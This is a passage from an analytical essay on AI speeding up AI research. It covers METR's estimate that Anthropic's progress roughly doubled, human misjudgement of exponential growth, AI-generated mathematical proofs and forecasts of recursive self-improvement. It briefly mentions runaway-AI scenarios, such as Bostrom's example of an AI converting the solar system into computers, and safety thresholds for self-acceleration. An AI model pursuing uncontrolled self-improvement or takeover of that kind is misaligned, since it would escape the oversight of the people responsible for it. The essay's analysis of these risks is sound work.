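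The main public evidence is scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimates that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released.

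The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the scores, so it understates the uncertainty. With other analysis choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

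The index also mainly covers tasks with easily checked answers, where AI does best, so it may overstate general progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had estimated that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was about the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

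### Where the extra speed came from

METR, which had Anthropic's compute records, is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in progress. More chips would be the most obvious explanation, but Anthropic's training compute was already growing during the earlier period, so it would have had to start growing faster to explain the acceleration.

If that is right, software progress must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. In the industry-wide figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective computing power grew about elevenfold a year, with a factor of 3.75 from more and better chips and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. Doubling that pace means growing about 127-fold in a year. If chips still supply only 3.75, algorithms have to supply a factor of 34. Three years at the old rate would give a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), so Anthropic would now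 be making more than three years' worth of algorithmic progress every year. This calculation is rough, because Anthropic's own figures may differ from the industry's, but it shows how surprising METR's estimate is and why it matters whether the index exaggerates.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20. If AI accounts for 80% of that 10-point increase, the models would have gained 12 points a year without it, so AI makes their progress about 1.7 times as fast.

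Anthropic had already said something similar. In its August risk report, the company judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its tests no longer captured all of the models' improvement. METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

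The 80% is a judgement, and there are good reasons to doubt that the share was that high from the start. METR itself thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview to human research rather than AI assistance. The article also suggests that the model may simply have been larger than its predecessors.

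The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Claude was writing very little of Anthropic's code then. A separate Epoch AI analysis found faster progress with reasoning models on three measures and no acceleration on a fourth. A new training method can therefore produce a jump of the size that METR found. The earlier jump can't explain the later one, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024, but another new training method might.

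People still run AI research, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

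Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His argument is reasonable, but the public has been given a conclusion without the best evidence for it, which only METR and Anthropic have seen. Even they are unsure how to fit that evidence together, and much of it has more than one plausible interpretation.

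The dispute has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

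### OpenAI and Google

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has set a goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong, according to The Indian Express. The company also warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios. Neither statement includes a measure of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. Its researchers' use of AI has grown far faster than the number of experiments they run, so heavy use is not proof of faster research.

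Google DeepMind and other companies backed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. Google DeepMind's clearest published case of AI improving AI is AlphaEvolve, which produced only small savings. In their long study for the company, Genewein and colleagues say only that weak loops of AI improving AI are arguably running already.

### What a doubled pace implies

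If METR is right, at least some of the extra code at Anthropic is useful. Capabilities grew about twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if AI only helps people produce more unimportant work. METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

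A doubled pace does not by itself make acceleration self-sustaining, because progress would have to keep speeding up with staff and chips held fixed. Anthropic has not held them fixed. An average over one year also doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose two companies' models each used to gain 4 points a quarter. Over the next year, one company's models gain 8 points every quarter, while the other's gain 5, 7, 9 and 11. Both gain 32 points, twice as many as before, but only the second company's progress is still accelerating.

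We also can't compare METR's result directly with the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, which requires each extra ECI point to add at least 15% to research effort. METR measured the pace of progress, and the effort needed for a given pace depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the effort doubles the pace, then a pace 1.7 times as fast means AI has multiplied research effort by 1.7. If doubling the pace takes four times the effort, AI has multiplied research effort by almost 3. Under the second assumption, Anthropic's staff could be right that AI makes them four times as productive, but their models would improve only twice as fast.

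As long as AI mainly assists people, the work that only people can do also limits the speedup, as in the imaginary laboratory where AI wrote all the code. Even if its pace has doubled, Anthropic could be close to such a limit or well short of it.

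## How well human intuition handles fast growth and superior machines

When Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four or even twelve times as productive, they had to compare the work they had done with what they would have done without AI, which people are often bad at. People also tend to underestimate compounding growth, and they may misjudge how much more capable than them a machine is. These errors don't all go in the same direction, so we can't correct for them just by expecting more change or less.

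### Feeling faster

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affected experienced programmers' speed. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

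If a task took 100 minutes by hand, it took 119 with AI, yet the typical developer believed AI had saved half an hour. One plausible reason is that asking for code and waiting for it is less tiring than writing it. The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general, since these developers knew their projects so well that the tools of early 2025 could do little to help them. But even though they had just done the work themselves, they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

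METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and they took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

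METR's trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI doesn't help, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 20. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, METR measures no benefit.

By early 2026, developers were therefore probably right that AI helped them, but the second trial can't show whether they had become better at judging how much it helped. METR also runs surveys with separate questions about speed and the value of the work. It considers them useful but flawed, mainly because it finds that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

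### Guessing at exponential growth

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported the classic experiment on compounding growth in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). Participants saw an index of air pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and estimated its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so if the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. Nine out of ten participants guessed less than half of that. In many versions of the task, two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

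According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a follow-up by Wagenaar and a colleague, the 1975 answers fit a simple model in which people compound the growth rather than extend a straight line, but use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would continue the pollution series with 181, 221, 270, 330 and 403, and the last figure would be too low by a factor of more than fifty.

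A true straight-line guess does even worse over longer periods. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as estimated, it goes from 1 to 3 in the first year. Someone who expects the same gain of 2 every year will predict 11 after five years and 21 after ten, but compounding gives 243 and about 59,000.

In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested the bias on something people cared about, the spread of COVID-19. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) reports their three online studies with Americans. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

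The other two studies tested whether help improved people's guesses. In one, a short warning that cases doubled every three days made guesses less linear, but corrected only part of the error. The comparison group wasn't told the doubling time, so some of the improvement may have come from having that extra fact. The last study avoided this problem by giving everyone the doubling time. It asked participants to estimate the number of cases 15 days later, and half of them first made a guess for every third day in between. Their final estimates were about 2.7 times as large as those of people who guessed in one go (173% higher).

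Instruction helped in 2020, though it hadn't in 1975. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn because the virus threatened them personally. The kind of instruction probably matters too, since people who work through the doublings one at a time calculate the answer instead of guessing it. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the research with German students in November 2020, after months of public talk about exponential growth. The bias was about as strong as before, and one simple educational exercise again reduced it.

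Knowing about the bias isn't enough to avoid it. In the experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the people estimating case numbers believed that others would guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. They did better when they saw doubling times instead of percentage growth rates. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* badly underestimated growth on an ordinary graph but came close on a logarithmic one, where each step up the axis multiplies the number by the same amount.

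People judge exponential decline better than exponential growth, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. They may therefore find it easier to grasp that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year than to grasp the equivalent fact that efficiency triples every year.

These findings matter most for people who judge AI progress by feel. Researchers who build growth models avoid most of the problem by calculating growth and plotting it on logarithmic graphs. But neither method is enough if the growth rate is rising. In Ord's example, monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on. Someone who correctly compounds the first quarter's growth would expect capability to be almost nine times as high after a year, but it would be about 310 times as high.

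### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people also misjudge the scale of intelligence by picturing the village idiot near one end and Einstein near the other. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he puts the two at almost the same point. If he is right, an AI could look stupid for a long time and then pass the whole human range too quickly for anyone to react.

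He offers this diagnosis without testing it on anyone, but it is plausible because people spend their lives comparing themselves with other people. The fastest sprinters reach about 44 kilometres an hour, and an ordinary adult manages perhaps 25. That difference would decide a race between them, but it hardly matters when comparing either of them with an aircraft.

How narrow the human range is depends on what you measure. Almost every adult speaks a language fluently and no chimpanzee does, so on that measure the village idiot is very close to Einstein. If you count important discoveries in physics instead, the village idiot and the chimpanzee both score zero, and Einstein is far above them. Yudkowsky can reply that both humans have the same kind of brain, so a small difference in the brain must make a large difference to the results. But then small differences in ability matter a great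 deal, and an AI might need years of work to cross the human range.

A chess program first beat a human in a tournament game in 1967, and it took another thirty years for one, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman Go in three days. These times aren't directly comparable, because chess programs improved only as fast as their engineers found better methods and faster computers, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with a finished learning method that had taken people decades to develop. A self-improving AI would presumably fall somewhere in between, because it would have to find better methods but could do so faster than people.

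Mathematics in 2026 looks much more like the rapid passage that Yudkowsky described. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that when mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, some were already nostalgic for the beginning of the year, when people still led all the research. Three weeks later, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the subject's most famous open problem.

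But models that can prove such theorems still do badly at judging research proposals. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility of an AI that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggles to plan a wedding. Such an AI has no single position on Yudkowsky's scale, and people will misjudge it if they judge all its abilities by its best or worst one.

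### What players learned from AlphaZero and AlphaGo

People may be able to learn from a superior machine's moves even if they can't foresee them. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with AlphaZero and some of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

Researchers first searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's network for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible chess concept, and kept it only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's choices in those positions, all four did better on new positions that used the same ideas than they had on the first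 set.

The lesson carried over to positions the grandmasters hadn't seen, which is encouraging. But there were only four players and no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues had also excluded concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many. Grandmasters are also among the people best placed to learn them.

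The evidence from Go covers far more people. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to rate each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also more often made new moves that were good.

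Players could have raised their scores just by memorising the openings that AI programs prefer, so the improvement doesn't prove that they understood why those moves were better. But they had long tried to improve by studying each other, with little success, so access to superhuman programs is by far the most likely reason for the change, though it still left them weaker than the programs.

One exception came in 2023, when Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding its stones in a way it failed to detect. Another AI, trained to look for weaknesses in the program, had found this trick. A player who is far weaker than a machine overall can therefore still learn to beat it, at least until somebody fixes the flaw.

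### How far mathematicians have followed the proofs

Mathematics is a harder test, because people have to follow a machine's reasoning about things they have never understood themselves.

One of the best cases is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training AI. Multiplying two square grids of numbers with *n* rows takes roughly n^ω arithmetic steps, where the exponent ω (omega) depends on the method. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in 1969, and before October 2026 the record was 2.371177, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers, and IFLScience reported that most experts thought it would eventually reach 2. Quanta Magazine (2021) traced this hope partly to a sense of how the world ought to be. Strassen, however, believed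 the lowest possible exponent was above 2, according to *The Meaning of Omega* (2011).

He was right. An OpenAI model proved in October that the exponent is at most 9/4, and in November that it is exactly 9/4. For 10,000 rows, an exponent of 9/4 means about ten times as many steps as an exponent of 2, ignoring constant factors.

Mathematicians understood the October proof quickly. OpenAI's argument showed that fast methods for multiplying matrices exist but didn't give one. By the end of the month, Pass (2026) had constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, identified the main breakthrough and explained how it related to earlier work. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that no combination of the same ingredients can produce a lower exponent.

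Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, reduced the argument to a comparison a student can follow. They define a measure of how much matrix multiplication can be extracted from multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each. They show that this measure is at least a^(4/3). It is also at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω), because multiplying the polynomials takes only about 2a − 1 multiplications. Both bounds can hold for very large *a* only if 4/3 is at most 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

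Doğan and colleagues also applied the new principle to an object Strassen had described in 1987. A few lines of algebra gave an exponent below 2.3212, which would have beaten the record at any time until October 2026. For decades, experts had lacked only one idea needed for a better answer, and once they had it, they could use it themselves. We would expect this if Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that can be explained.

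The November proof is harder. It starts with a network that checks a list for repeated items. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that an exponent below 9/4 would let researchers compress many such networks into one smaller than the proven minimum for that task. That minimum turned out to be a major discovery in its own right. Researchers had been trying to prove something like it since the early 1970s, and OpenAI published it without pointing this out.

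Ryan Williams and Or Zamir, two computer scientists outside the company, spotted it while reading the paper. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir found the text long, confusing and badly written, and that Williams couldn't yet explain the method precisely, though he called it a completely new framework. But they had had the proof for only ten days, while mathematicians had several weeks with the October proof.

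Mathematicians understand much less of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. Levent Alpöge, who produced the proof with Claude, released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The checkers accepted the proof within a day, but Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," the mathematician James Maynard said.

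The length of Alpöge's proof may be misleading, since he expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann feita por IA?* reports that OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł said he had shortened the argument to half a page. But experts recognised many of the ideas in the October proof. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating says that Alpöge's looks completely different at first glance, so it may take much longer to shorten.

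Some of the difficulty comes from how AI writes. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Two AI proofs of the same proposition were nearly twice as similar to each other, in the earlier results they cited, as an AI proof was to a human one. AI and human proofs were more likely to differ when the mathematics was more complex. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) adds that a proof can be too slick, making hard steps look as easy as routine ones. Better writing would help, and AI tools will probably get better at it.

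It is harder to work out how anyone could have thought of the proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof that begins where Yuen's own paper had got stuck. Yuen found OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque" because the crucial step appears as a leap of intuition. Russell Impagliazzo had a similar regret when AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption he had helped propose about how hard some problems are. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind it, which is often worth more than the solution.

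According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Scott Armstrong and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers expect people to understand a proof some weeks after it appears, whereas understanding used to come first. The October result on matrices fits that description well. But OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results at once that month, and few experts could explain any given one. Even if people can understand every proof in principle, they may fall further and further behind. OpenAI has set up groups of outside experts to explain some of the later results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

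### Expecting an explosion too readily

People who have learned to look out for exponential growth can easily overestimate it. In late March 2020, Lammers and colleagues told Americans that COVID-19 cases were doubling every three days and asked them to project the number of cases 15 days ahead. The United States had about 84,000 confirmed cases on 26 March. At that rate it would have had about 2.7 million on 10 April. The actual number was about 500,000, partly because people had stayed at home, so someone with a strong exponential growth bias might have made a better forecast than someone who calculated the growth correctly.

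The 1975 experiment has the same weakness. A participant who did not believe that pollution would grow 150-fold in five years may have been bad at arithmetic, or may have had reason to doubt that real pollution grows that fast. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most or all exponential processes eventually reach a limit, so an S-shaped curve may describe them better in the long run.

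Logarithmic graphs can make this error worse. People read them more accurately because they turn exponential growth into a straight line, but a straight line is also tempting to extend. A graph of spending on AI training, for example, doesn't show where the money for further growth would come from. If spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that spends $1 billion this year will have to spend about $9.5 trillion in ten years, roughly a third of what the American economy now produces in a year.

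A good story can also make an intelligence explosion seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, even though its scenario could happen only if the first one did. The invasion made the story easier to believe by supplying a reason for the break.

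Stories about runaway AI are full of specific details. In a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI that has to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers. Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless goal could go wrong, not predicting what the proof would take. But people remembered the image, and when the proof arrived, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The proof is strong evidence about AI's mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence about whether AI can run a research programme without people.

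One remedy is to break the story into steps and estimate each one. If an explosion needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is only about 33%. Yudkowsky warns that this method can make an outcome seem too unlikely, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People often forget that the later steps become more likely if the early ones happen, and they leave out other routes to the same result. Forethought, for example, considers acceleration far more likely if better chips and more chip factories can contribute than if it depends on software alone.

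## Whether the transition can be predicted in advance

Predicting an intelligence explosion involves four questions: when self-sustaining acceleration would begin, how fast it would go, what would follow, and whether people would recognise it at the time. Forecasts usually give a single date, which answers only the first. A good answer to one question doesn't supply the others. A forecaster could be right about the effects and wrong by decades about the start, just as a volcanologist may know which villages an eruption would bury without knowing the year.

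### Three early dates

In 1965 Good gave his opinion that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. He also guessed that the machine would contain a vast artificial neural network, and that guess has proved much more accurate than the date.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady progress of computer hardware. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Vinge was right that it would not arrive before 2005, but that was the easier half of the prediction, and 2030 is still about four years away.

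In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform about 10^26. If computers kept getting cheaper as he expected, $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. He expected the world to be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing by then, which would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains each year. The date depends heavily on using a billion as the threshold. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, a Singularity that needed only a million times human capacity would come ten years earlier. Kurzweil's date for a machine that could pass as human in conversation was 2029.

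Vinge and Kurzweil both extrapolated hardware trends because these were the most reliable. But such trends only show when enough computing power will become affordable, not when anyone will know how to use it. The three dates also refer to three different events, none of which is the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third, whenever they were made, put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions resembled non-experts', and recent predictions resembled older ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

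Their findings are a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI will arrive "in about twenty years". They don't show that AI always arrives later than people expect, because only short-range predictions could have failed by 2012. Many forecasters now give dates one or two years away, so their predictions can be checked much sooner.

### How recent forecasts have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute scored some of their forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened.

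| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result is the easiest to interpret. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Both predictions were too late, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were further off than the subject experts.

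Forecasters sometimes expect too much of AI. Before METR's trial in early 2025, economists predicted that AI would cut programmers' time by 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

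METR's own staff have misjudged AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes how one of them published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and by February found those about software engineering much too conservative. In a survey that spring, METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group of how much AI added to the value of their work. METR suspects they were remembering its finding that people overrate AI's help. That autumn, METR staff were surprised to find Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before.

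A low estimate of AI's value to your own work fits a pattern of people overcorrecting for their last mistake, although it is not strictly a prediction about Anthropic. Thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi thinks nobody should have been so surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in material published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

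### What current forecasts are forecasts of

Jack Clark gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that someone could then ask a system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do the work. His forecast is about full automation, and progress might still slow afterwards if each successor were harder to build than the last.

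Clark's company, Anthropic, has given an earlier date for a different event. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was sceptical. Claude has since helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematics is only one discipline, and the forecast's deadline is still a few months away.

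The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

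At that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human team without AI. This is a lower bar than full automation, because people might still add something useful alongside the AI. METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI already makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, it is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The scenario therefore predicted faster measurable progress than has occurred, but a slower rise in AI's contribution to it. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

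*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which estimated when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. A quarter of the experts gave dates before 2039, and another quarter gave dates after 2065.

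One occupation that is hard to automate could delay that event for years, so someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and the panel's milestone much later without contradicting themselves. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report. But these differences probably don't explain a twenty-year gap. People who expect superhuman AI researchers next year generally expect them to master most other office work soon afterwards. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after the first milestone.

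*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) helps explain this disagreement. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more of the research. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

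People inside the companies said they had watched one objection after another prove false. Sceptics replied that the companies have investors to impress. Both explanations are plausible, and the sample doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between them, since only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part.

### Why a threshold doesn't give a date

A model can state exactly what has to happen for AI progress to amplify itself and still say almost nothing about when. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number, which works much like the one for an epidemic:

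R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model after review, testing and training, and σ (sigma) measures how much harder the next improvement has become. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, but the effect dies away if R is below 1.

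If an improvement could raise later productivity by 10%, 60% of that benefit gets through, and the remaining problems become 5% harder, then R is 6/5, or 1.2. If overworked reviewers let only 40% of the benefit through, R is 0.8. A modest error in estimating how well a company reviews its code would therefore reverse the answer.

Burtsev ran the model with several values of *a*, keeping everything else the same. Superintelligence arrived after about 25 years with *a* at 3, and after about 11 with *a* at 6. The interval between broadly competent AI and superintelligence shrank by a larger proportion, from almost 12 years to under 3. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the possibilities, because nobody has measured *a* directly.

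Predictions of speed have the same problem even when they start from data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI already does all AI research. They use published estimates of the two exponents in Jones's equation, 1.40 for λ (the gain from extra researchers) and 1.01 for β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). In this scenario, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

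The first row of the table is their estimate. The other rows use the same equation and change only β.

| β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.20 | 2 years and 7 months |
| 1.30 | 5 years |
| 1.40 or more | Never |

The data are too imprecise to show which of these rows is right. The estimates of λ divided by β come from three areas of AI research, with 90% ranges of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges include values below 1, at which progress fades. The estimates also have biases in both directions. Companies were buying many more chips during the period the data cover, which may make research look more productive than it was, while most estimates leave out gains from better scaffolds and later training. The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and the equation doesn't give that date.

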